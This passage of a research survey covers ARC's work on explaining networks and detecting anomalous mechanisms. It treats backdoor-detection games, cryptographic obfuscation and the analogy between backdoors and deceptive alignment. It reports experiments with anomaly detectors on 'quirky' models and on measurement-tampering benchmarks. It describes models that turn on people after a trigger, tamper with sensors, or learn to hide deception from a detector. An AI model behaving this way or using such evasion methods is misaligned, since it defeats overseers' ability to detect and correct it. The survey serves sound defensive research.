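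ARC also lacks a general way to write down structure. Winer's best guess is that this would involve compression, but a short description isn't always a useful explanation. For example, a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed can exactly recreate AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. That program is nearly useless as an explanation because running it means repeating the training. Winer suggests that a suitable explanation might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before. He writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to understand one would be a huge red flag.

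The results for random networks assume Gaussian inputs, but real data has no such formula, so developers have to measure things like the share of a chatbot's users who want help with homework. Winer thinks this is acceptable, because training has shaped the model to look good to people and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. Developers could therefore learn about the data from samples, as long as they analyse the model mechanistically.

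In a simple case, the inputs come from a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. Developers can estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the model's average output for that Gaussian. This gives a smaller error than running the same samples through the model and averaging the outputs. ARC has done very little work on more realistic cases.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi's 2025 criticism of ARC covers the search for explanations as well as anomaly detection. He finds the no-coincidence principle doubtful even in pure mathematics. ARC's researchers could find a short heuristic argument for most of the famous statements they tried, but not for the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly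 expect it to be true, so ARC has to believe either that they are wrong or that everyone has missed a simple reason why it is true.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model that reads "Barack" continues with "Obama" for reasons that lie in American history, so an explanation of the model can only treat the pairing as a fact about its data. But if researchers can also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data, the explanation will never reveal a model that behaves well only as a strategy. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts an explanation can take as given.

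A related problem is how to allocate limited compute. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for the best explanation might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the model's deception. The search would have to focus on what the model itself knows, and Matolcsi wasn't sure that this even makes sense.

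One defender of ARC's approach replied that ordinary training already deals with this problem. Gradient descent finds a workable balance between memorising facts and deriving them from something more general by lowering the loss, without anyone specifying which facts to memorise. A good loss for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi answered that training only has to produce a model that performs well, but the search for explanations has to uncover scheming even when the scheming doesn't help explain the model's performance. It also has to ignore countless other details that are equally irrelevant to that performance.

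Hilton at first hoped to postpone the question of unexplained facts, but after discussing it with colleagues, he agreed that ARC can't avoid it in any realistic use, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. In 2025 its researchers thought they might have to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. They now aim to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and allow only facts about the outside data to remain unexplained. Given a chess-playing model and a particular opponent, they should be able to work out how much losing the queen reduces the model's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a series of games.

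He would prefer those facts to be the simplest set from which the model's performance follows. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it precisely requires describing the model. A search that favours simple facts should therefore reject it and look for the mechanism behind the behaviour.

He also thinks ARC no longer needs to divide a budget among things to explain. A single explanation, roughly as long as the model's list of weights, would describe all the structure that training created. The estimator would work out unstructured details when a question required them, and would do so more accurately with more computing time. Some choice remains about which facts to learn from the data.

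This answer is better than the one ARC had in 2025 because it replaces a vague boundary with a preference for simplicity that researchers could test. But it assumes that they can explain all of a trained network's computation, which is far more than anyone has achieved. Christiano accepts that the plan is now more ambitious and that more of the difficulty comes early. He expects that if ARC fails, it will probably fail even on networks in well-defined settings with no real-world data.

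### Very small probabilities

Another problem, which Hilton counts among the most serious, is that errors in the calculation can be larger than the probability being estimated. If the errors add up to one in a million, the calculation can't distinguish a catastrophe with a probability of one in a billion from one that never happens. The results for random networks are encouraging because the error was sometimes small even relative to a very small probability. But a trained model may have rare behaviours that depend on much more complicated connections.

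The answer also depends on which inputs the model will receive. Matolcsi gives the example of a model that waits for a signal before taking part in a coup. To estimate how likely the signal is, developers need an explanation that covers the inputs the model is likely to receive after deployment. They could train a second network to generate realistic inputs, which would make the question purely mathematical. But the second network would learn from real data, so they would have to explain its behaviour too.

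Much of ARC's theoretical work assumed a slow but reliable judge, which could serve as the catastrophe detector. For example, a weaker, trusted model might think for a very long time about each output of a stronger one. Such a detector could still help with training if ARC could estimate, without running it each time, how often it would go off. Matolcsi knew of no plan for using the detector to find the relevant parts of the stronger model.

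### Christiano's odds

In 2021, Christiano put the chance of solving ELK in the worst case at 50%, where solving it means finding a solution for every possible predictor. In 2026, he put the chance of ARC reaching its most ambitious goals in time at 10%. To do that, ARC would have to find explanations for trained models automatically, apply the method to real data and get good enough estimates, all before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Because the two estimates are for different outcomes, the drop from 50% to 10% doesn't show that he has become five times less hopeful.

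He is much more confident about some parts of the plan than others. He thinks all computational behaviour very likely has a good explanation, but he gives less than a 50% chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network.

A closer comparison is the 10–20% chance of success that, according to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans in 2025. Matolcsi put the chance at about zero. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, but said the stakes were so high that he would have been obliged to stay at ARC if he had thought the chance was any higher. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

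## Backdoors as a test of telling two mechanisms apart

Backdoors are a clean test for mechanistic anomaly detection because researchers can plant them on purpose and choose the trigger. A backdoored model has two mechanisms that can produce the same output, an ordinary one and the backdoor. Unlike in the vault example, the researchers know which mechanism acted in every case.

For this reason, the Alignment Research Center proposed backdoors as a first test in 2022. Any method that can tell a safe diamond from a doctored camera should also be able to tell a triggered output from an ordinary one, and even very small networks can contain backdoors. The test becomes much harder if the defender has to commit to a method before the attacker designs the backdoor. Its weakness is that backdoors are artificial, while ELK needs methods that can distinguish between mechanisms nobody planted. For example,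 a language model might write that a character screams because it represents the character as scared, or as excited.

### Recognising a trigger is easier than finding one

A defender who receives a model and a suspicious input only has to decide whether that input triggers a backdoor, while one who receives the model "at rest", with no input, has to decide whether any input would. ARC expected the first task to be "radically easier", because the defender can examine how the model processes the given input and doesn't have to search for a trigger.

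*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives a precise version of the harder task. The trigger is a small patch of fixed pixels that forces a chosen answer, whatever the rest of the image contains. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a patch is complete for a complexity class called $\Sigma_2^P$, which most computer scientists believe contains problems harder than any in NP. For a problem in NP, such as a large sudoku, a proposed solution is easy to check. Here, even checking one proposed patch means ruling out every image on which it might fail. (This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may be much easier.)

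Cryptography can make backdoors harder to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can keep a secret way to get any application approved by altering it slightly. For some simple kinds of model, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for one class of deep networks, even unlimited computing power isn't enough to tell them apart reliably. Honest networks in this class contain the same kind of exploitable inputs, and the dishonest trainer's only advantage is knowing how to find them.

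These results concern models before they receive an input. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that works when an input arrives, by adding random noise to it and averaging the model's answers. This can cancel a small malicious change, but the defender has to know roughly how large the change could be, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can plan around it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) also aims to correct the outputs without detecting a backdoor, and succeeds when the correct labels approximately follow a linear or polynomial function.

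### The game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies recognition as a two-player game. The functions in the game output 0 or 1 and come from a class $\mathcal{F}$ that both players know.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. A random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ fixes the trigger, $x^*$.
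3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger but agree almost everywhere else:

$$P_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\leq\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender gets the function's complete description and as many random inputs, with its outputs, as they have time to use. They then accept or reject.

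The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one, and also wins if the attacker's $f^*$ breaks the rule in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could pick any two functions that differ on a single input and use that input as the trigger. Nothing would mark one of the functions as the original. It also matters that the attacker picks the original function before learning the trigger. Suppose each function in the class has a 20-bit password, so it outputs 1 for that input and 0 for the other 1,048,575, and all inputs are equally likely. The trigger is almost certainly not the original function's password, so $f^*$ can only disagree with the original on the trigger if the trigger is the password of $f^*$. The defender can therefore reject whenever the output is 1, and will be wrong about once in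 a million games.

If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing $f$, the defender can only guess. The attacker uses the lock that the trigger opens as $f$ and a lock with another random password as $f^*$, which removes a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender receives a random lock and an unrelated input that doesn't open it.

### A defender with unlimited time

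With no limit on computation, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number $d$ for which some set of $d$ inputs can be given every possible combination of outputs by functions in the class. For example, suppose each function outputs 1 for numbers above some threshold and 0 for the rest. These functions can give any single number either output, but none gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger, so $d=1$. For neural networks, $d$ is similar to the number of parameters.

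Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of winning lies between two bounds, as long as these are above one half:

$$1-15d\varepsilon\;\leq\;P(\text{win})\;\leq\;1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$$

If $d$ is 1,000 and the two functions may disagree on one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of games. If they may disagree on one in a thousand, no defender can win more than 50.05%.

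The defender wins by learning the function again several times and taking a majority vote. In the one-in-a-million example, the defender collects about 200,000 random inputs with the given function's outputs and uses them to predict the output on the suspicious input. They repeat this with fresh samples and reject the input if most predictions differ from the given function's output. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input where $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, so most predictions are based on data that fits the original function. Each sample is also large enough for the defender to predict that function with an error rate of at most 0.5%.

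This stops working when $\varepsilon$ approaches $1/d$. The attacker can then choose $d$ inputs on which the functions in the class produce every combination of outputs, and flip the output on one of them. The new function is as ordinary as the old one, so relearning can't reveal the change.

### A defender with limited time

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate any function in it from random examples. The defender can use such an algorithm for the vote, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

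A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, the functions look random, so any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore can't find a valid $f^*$, and the defender wins by accepting everything, but nobody can learn such a function from examples. A less trivial version gives each function one written exception, and the defender checks whether the input is that exception. The proof assumes that everyone can consult a shared source of random bits. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that ordinary cryptography could replace this source, and they had no natural example of such a class.

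Decision trees come closest. A decision tree asks about one bit of the input at a time, and each answer leads to another question or to a "leaf" that gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them reach a particular leaf after $k$ different questions. Let $k$ and $k^*$ be the depths at which the trigger reaches a leaf in the original and backdoored trees. Every input that reaches both of those leaves gets different outputs from the two trees, so

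$$2^{-(k+k^*)}\leq\varepsilon$$

Suppose the trees have 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-40}$, so that $k+k^*$ is at least 40. A random input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf at depth 20 or more, because fewer than one input in a million reaches any given leaf that deep and there are only 1,000 leaves. The attacker chose the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random, so $k$ is almost certainly below 20 and $k^*$ above it. The defender therefore rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more.

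This needs no examples and takes only as long as running the tree once, which is far faster than any method of learning the tree. It checks how the function reached its output, so it is a small working example of mechanistic anomaly detection.

The same idea is harder to apply to formulas made of AND and OR gates. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on a single input, yet every gate in it receives each combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A defender who looked for gates receiving unusual combinations would miss the backdoor. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that almost never outputs 1, so a detector may have to rewrite a model's computation before anything in it looks unusual.

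### Obfuscation

An attacker can also do the rewriting. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that takes a circuit and returns a scrambled one with the same behaviour. If two circuits of the same size behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. This is loosely like scrambling either $(a+b)^2$ or $a^2+2ab+b^2$, which always give the same result, so that nobody could tell which formula the programmer started with. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to build such an obfuscator if four established assumptions in cryptography hold. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, backdoors that depend on these obfuscators are still far from practical.

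Christiano and colleagues prove that if obfuscators exist, along with functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing against circuits of polynomial size. The original circuit uses a secret key to produce outputs that look like coin tosses. The backdoored circuit gives the opposite output only on the trigger. To a defender without the key, the wrong output looks as random as the right one, and the obfuscation hides that the circuit treats the trigger separately.

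A defender with unlimited time would still win, since the two circuits disagree on so few inputs. The circuit contains the evidence, but nobody can extract it in a reasonable time. Neural networks can compute whatever such circuits compute, so no efficient method that examines only the finished weights can work on every network. This limit applies to probes, anomaly scores and ARC's explanations.

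Ordinary training may not be able to hide a backdoor this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those labels installs the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule that defines the trigger. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted recovery. But the defender needs correctly labelled examples of the trigger, and has none if the model has never misbehaved.

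### Watching the model train

In 2026, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that obfuscated weights would make the usual mechanistic analysis hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to start earlier, by monitoring training and recording each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. If a model learned that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, the explanation built from this record would include that fact. An estimate of how often the model causes a catastrophe would then take the fact into account, even if no human knew it.

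The game offers some support for this. A defender who had the attacker's original key could compute the correct output on the trigger and see that the circuit gives the opposite. For a trained network, the training record might serve the same purpose as the key.

No one has proved whether it does. Winer presents it as ARC's belief, and says that recovering these facts during training "seems likely" to be possible. ARC had earlier suggested a version of the game in which the defender can see all of the attacker's computation. An efficient defence in that version would be much better evidence than the example of the key.

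The record would also have to be complete. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Someone who checked every training step but not the source of those numbers would find nothing wrong.

### When no efficient test exists

In the obfuscated circuit, there is a simple test for the trigger, which is to compare the input with $x^*$, but the defender can't find that test. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises a worse possibility, that two mechanisms could differ even though no efficient test exists to tell them apart.

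Its closest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test $n$, pick a random smaller number $a$ and check whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. The composite number $561=3\times11\times17$ also passes for every choice of $a$, because 2, 10 and 16 (each factor minus one) all happen to divide 560. An AI that used only this test to search for a prime with some rare extra property might return a number like 561. Similarly, a planner might return a plan that tampers with the sensors, and nothing in its predictor would distinguish that plan from a good one.

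The Fermat test isn't a real counterexample to the claim that "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished", because better tests for primes exist, and ARC had no other counterexample. But people used the Fermat test for a long time before they found the better ones, and an AI might be in the same position. The post gives about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no efficient test exists, rewarding honest answers can't help, because gradient descent has no honest reporter to find. One fallback is to protect the sensors so well that tampering is harder than doing the task.

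### How far the analogy with deceptive alignment goes

ARC's *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) gives the motive for this work. Current training methods are good at improving a model's average behaviour but give no good guarantee about the worst case. A model that behaves well only while it seems to be in training is like one with a backdoor. In this analogy, $f$ is a model that is cooperative everywhere, $f^*$ is the deceptive model, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, and $x^*$ is an input that leads the deceptive model to turn on people.

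The theorem about unlimited computation seems encouraging at first. The defender wins exactly when the disagreement between the two models is small compared with $1/d$, and it should be that small, because training would probably remove the deception if the models disagreed often on the training data.

Unlike the attacker in the game, gradient descent does not have to work with a random trigger. A deceptive model acts against people when it concludes that it is no longer in training, and that conclusion depends on its own reasoning. Relearning works in the game because fresh samples are unlikely to contain the trigger or anything that reveals it. But if ordinary training produced one deceptive model, repeating the training could produce several that respond to the same cue, and they would then vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Other ways of pushing a model towards "normal" behaviour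 may also favour deception.

In other respects the game is too pessimistic. Gradient descent is very unlikely to produce a cryptographic obfuscator by accident, and developers can see the training data and every step of training. ARC still thinks that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people already understand little of what happens inside one. Training against a detector can also push a model to evade it, as the attacker in the game tries to do. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models against a deception detector in a realistic coding environment, and some learned to hide their deception from it.

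Defences like the one for decision trees seem the most likely to carry over, because they don't involve learning the model again. A detector that could spot the computation a model uses to conclude that it has left training would work however the trigger arose. This assumes that such a computation stands out. A planted backdoor has a separate mechanism by design, but a schemer may not. David Matolcsi's objection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* is that a schemer may behave well and betray people for the same reason.

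ARC has suggested changing the game to bring it closer to the real problem. In one version, the attacker could choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. This would resemble a model whose behavior changes only when its input contains evidence its trainers could not have faked.

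## Experiments with anomaly detectors

Researchers can build a working anomaly detector without a formal definition of an explanation. They run the model on the trusted set, record some internal features for each example, and fit a probability distribution to those features. They then record the same features for each new input and classify the input as anomalous if its features lie far enough from the distribution.

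The features are usually activations, which the detector treats as a list of numbers, without using information about how the model computes or uses them. Since 2023, several groups have built test models to find out whether such detectors can tell one mechanism from another.

### Distance from the trusted set

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the way features vary together. Let $\mu$ be the average feature vector on the trusted set, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, a table of each feature's variance and each pair's covariance. The distance of a new feature vector $x$ is

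$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

As an invented example, suppose the vault's predictor has two features. One rises when the camera is going to show a diamond, and the other rises when the pressure plate is going to register its weight. Each has a variance of 1 on the trusted set, and their covariance is 0.8 because the same diamond affects both sensors. If a new input differs from the average by $u$ on the first feature and $v$ on the second, the formula becomes

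$$d^2=\frac{u^2+v^2-1.6\,uv}{0.36}$$

| New input | $u,\ v$ | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features high | 2, 2 | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| One high, one low | 1, −1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Both features very high | 3, 3 | 4.24 | 3.16 |

In the second row, each feature is only one standard deviation from its average, but the features normally rise and fall together, so the combination is rare. A detector should flag this kind of combination if someone has tampered with one sensor. The input in the third row gets the same score, although its features rise and fall together as usual. It may be a case without tampering that is more extreme than anything in the trusted set, and the distance alone can't distinguish it from the input in the second row.

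Real models have thousands of activations per layer. When there are fewer trusted examples than activations, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so researchers first compress the activations or adjust the matrix.

### What an AUROC measures

A detector needs a threshold before it can raise an alarm, and the best threshold depends on the cost of false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing one, researchers use the AUROC, which they calculate by comparing every anomalous case with every normal one:

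$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[s(a_i)>s(b_j)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score, $a_1,\dots,a_m$ are the anomalous cases and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ are the normal ones. A tie counts as half. If two anomalous cases score 3.2 and 6.3, and three normal ones score 1.0, 2.1 and 3.5, the anomalous case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

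A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 95%. A threshold that flags 1% of normal cases then catches only about half of the anomalous ones. If 100 cases in 100,000 are anomalous, people would have to check roughly 1,050 alarms to find about 50 anomalies, and would miss the rest.

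### Alice and Bob

The best-known test models come from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 "quirky" models.

Each prompt named either Alice or Bob. The training answers were correct for Alice and followed a faulty rule for Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob raises the first digit of the sum by one, so he thinks that 12 + 14 is 36. He also believes that a region's capital is its most populous city, and that a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. A faulty rule can still give the correct answer, as when a region's capital is its most populous city.

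Mallen and colleagues also ranked the questions by difficulty, labeling the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard. This let them test whether a method trained on easy, truthful cases still worked on hard, untruthful ones.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" first tests whether a probe trained on Alice's prompts still reports the truth on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also what the model is about to say, so a probe could learn to read either one, much as a reporter can become a direct translator or a human simulator. The two can differ in Bob's prompts, where the model is trained to make systematic errors, so testing the probe there shows which one it learned.

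Probes on the middle layers mostly still predicted the correct answer when the model output Bob's wrong answer. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's above-chance performance, on the kind of data it was trained on, was at least 95% of the best layer's.

To express the results on one scale, they calculated how much of the gap between a weak and a strong probe each method recovered:

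$$\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

AUROC here measures how well a probe separates true answers from false ones. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method compared the activations when the same question ended in each of its two possible answers. When trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, it recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. When the training questions were also easy and the test questions hard, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 79% between a floor of 53% and a ceiling of 87%.

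This is encouraging for ELK, but the setup favours the probes. The models had learned to answer the same kinds of question correctly for Alice, and most of the fine-tuning changed the original weights only slightly. When Mallen and colleagues let fine-tuning change all the weights, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69%, excluding the largest model.

They also tested whether a detector could flag Bob's prompts without any examples of them. They trained a probe on every layer using Alice's easy questions, combined the probes' outputs for each question into a feature vector, and fitted a Gaussian to these vectors. They used the Mahalanobis distance to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The AUROC averaged 94% across the supervised probing methods.

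The anomaly detector scored close to 100% on almost every dataset where the model had learned to treat Alice and Bob very differently. Its results were weak on capital cities, authors and science questions, where the model had not learned to do so. The city populations dataset was excluded from the test because all its easy questions had the same answer.

### More names and more detectors

The trusted prompts all contained the word "Alice" and the anomalous ones all contained "Bob". EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by checking which name was in the prompt. Realistic triggers are likely to be much subtler.

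In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the names Alice and Bob with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names with easy questions. The test set used the other 12 names from each group with hard questions, so a new name no longer indicated Bob. With Mistral 7B and a simple distance-based detector, the extra names improved detection only on the modular addition dataset, and often made it much worse on the others.

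Johnston and colleagues then compared many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors differed in the features they used:

- **Activations**, either raw or after another network had re-expressed them. One such network was a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector using a few features from a large learned dictionary.
- **Attribution**, an estimate of how much the final answer would change if part of the network produced its average activation instead of its actual one. This measures what an activation does, as well as its value.
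- **Probe shift**, an estimate of how much the same kind of change would disturb a probe that predicts the model's answer.
- **Signs of error**, such as a probe trained to recognise common misconceptions, or how far an answer moved when the prompt suggested that the answer was "no".

The detectors also differed in how they turned features into a score. The local outlier factor compares how sparse the trusted examples are around a new input with how sparse they are around its neighbours. The "quantum entropy" score rescales the features so that the trusted data has equal spread in every direction, then gives weight to the direction in which the test data has the most extra spread. Calculating this score requires the whole batch of test inputs, but not their labels. Johnston and colleagues call this the offline setting, as opposed to the online setting, where a detector must judge each input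 as it arrives.

| Features | Score | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Quantum entropy | Offline | 94% | 79% |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | Online | 85% | 76% |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | Online | 82% | 74% |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | Online | 85% | 73% |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | Online | 83% | 64% |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | Online | 85% | 74% |
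| Misconception probe | Raw | Online | 64% | not reported |
| Rephrased prompts | Raw | Online | 51% | not reported |

The best result depends on having many examples of the same anomaly. Bob uses one faulty rule per dataset, so his prompts can form a cluster. EleutherAI noted that this advantage might disappear if every anomaly were of a new kind. The online setting is also closer to what developers would need to stop a first betrayal by a model.

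The averages hide very large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average AUROC of all the detectors, with the best in brackets.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 86–96% (98–100%) | 89–97% (100%) |
| City populations | 91% (99%) | 49% (58%) |
| Hemispheres | 80% (95%) | 52% (58%) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 74% (96%) | 53% (56%) |
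| Science questions | 52% (64%) | 42% (57%) |
| Whether a review is positive | 49% (76%) | 53% (74%) |

On arithmetic, at least one detector was nearly perfect for each model. On all the other tasks, the average detector for Llama did about as well as chance. The figures in brackets, which are for the best detector, overstate what is achievable in practice, because picking that detector would require knowing which cases were anomalous. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that the methods may be useful where the stakes are low.

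### Why the detectors failed

One explanation is that there was sometimes little to detect. Llama gave less confident answers than Mistral on the non-arithmetic tasks. It also had not properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere, science and sentence questions. But it had learned to do so for city populations and reviews, and most detectors failed there too. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* calls Llama "unambiguously quirky" on the datasets where detection was hard, and concludes that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods would not reliably detect.

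Some datasets were also badly unbalanced. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A detector trained on the easy questions would flag almost every hard question as anomalous, regardless of the name attached to it.

The most informative finding concerns the distance between the two groups inside the network. For each layer, Johnston and colleagues calculated

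$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\text{total variance of the activations}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation vector for that group's prompts. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

A distance-based detector can be expected to work when the distance is large, but detectors that looked quite different followed the same pattern. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with that of a count of new dictionary features in the sparse autoencoder. So the activation-based detectors were mostly drawing the same distinction, and trying more of them would probably not have helped much.

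This also leaves developers unable to predict whether a detector will work, because they can't calculate $S$ without knowing which cases are anomalous. They could calculate the variance of the model's outputs, but it explained only about 21% of the differences in separation.

Attribution was supposed to get closer to the mechanism. A model might compute both Alice's answer and Bob's for every prompt and choose between them at the end, in which case most of its activations would look the same either way. EleutherAI found some support for a late switch. By comparing identical prompts with the names exchanged, the group identified one connection, between layers 30 and 31 of Mistral, that played a large part in the change of behaviour on several datasets. (This comparison needs known examples of the anomaly, so it can't serve as a detector.)

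EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use activations alone. Attribution did help when the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, raising the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on Mistral from 57% with activations to 91%. Combining mechanistic features with activations helped little. After the results on Llama, EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority until someone had a substantially new idea.

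### Tampering with measurements

In a quirky model, the anomaly is a wrong answer. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a test closer to the vault example, in which several measurements can all falsely indicate a good outcome. Each of their four datasets has a trusted set, where the measurements always match the truth, and a wider untrusted set, where they sometimes don't.

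| Dataset | What should be true | Measurements | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short Python program leaves a diamond object in a list | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed description | Programs built only from actions that can't fool the measurements |
| Generated stories | An AI company reaches its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Simple stories written from fewer types of prompt |
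| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three signs that someone edited the text as the condition requires | Texts that use conditions and edits with no misleading overlap |
| Function correctness | A piece of code is correct | Whether it passes each test | Functions of at most four lines |

In one vault program, the "protector" changes the list's methods so that the list always reports the right shine and prints the word "Diamond". The list already contains a rock as hard as a diamond. When the robber then takes the diamond, all three measurements still come out positive.

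When the measurements are positive, Roger and colleagues call the case a real positive if the diamond is there and a fake positive if it isn't. They score a detector by its AUROC at distinguishing real from fake positives within the untrusted set. This is a better test than distinguishing trusted from untrusted cases, because a detector can't do well just by flagging inputs that differ from the trusted set.

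The techniques start from a language model trained to predict the measurements, including the tampered ones. The simplest baseline skips this step and trains only on the trusted set, in the hope that the model learns about diamonds and not about measurements. The others include the following:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering.** When the measurements contradict each other, someone has probably tried to tamper and only partly succeeded. A probe learns to recognise these cases, and researchers then use it on cases where all the measurements are positive.
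- **Dirtiness probing.** A probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones. Fake positives may look even less like the trusted cases than real ones do.
- **Probing after concept erasure.** Researchers remove from the activations the direction that shows whether all the measurements are positive, then train a probe on the trusted set. With that direction gone, the probe may have to rely on the truth.
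- **Exclusion fine-tuning.** The model learns to predict each measurement everywhere, but learns the overall verdict from only part of the untrusted data. The aim is to give it no reason to connect signs of tampering with a positive verdict.

The first of these is a practical version of ARC's idea that half-finished tampering makes the cameras disagree.

For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained a detector on the true labels, which developers would not have in practice. On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. On the stories, the three probing techniques beat them, but exclusion fine-tuning did poorly, and some probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 50%, which means they tended to rank fake positives above real ones. On text properties, only the probes for dirtiness and evidence of tampering improved on the baselines, and on function correctness,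 no technique did.

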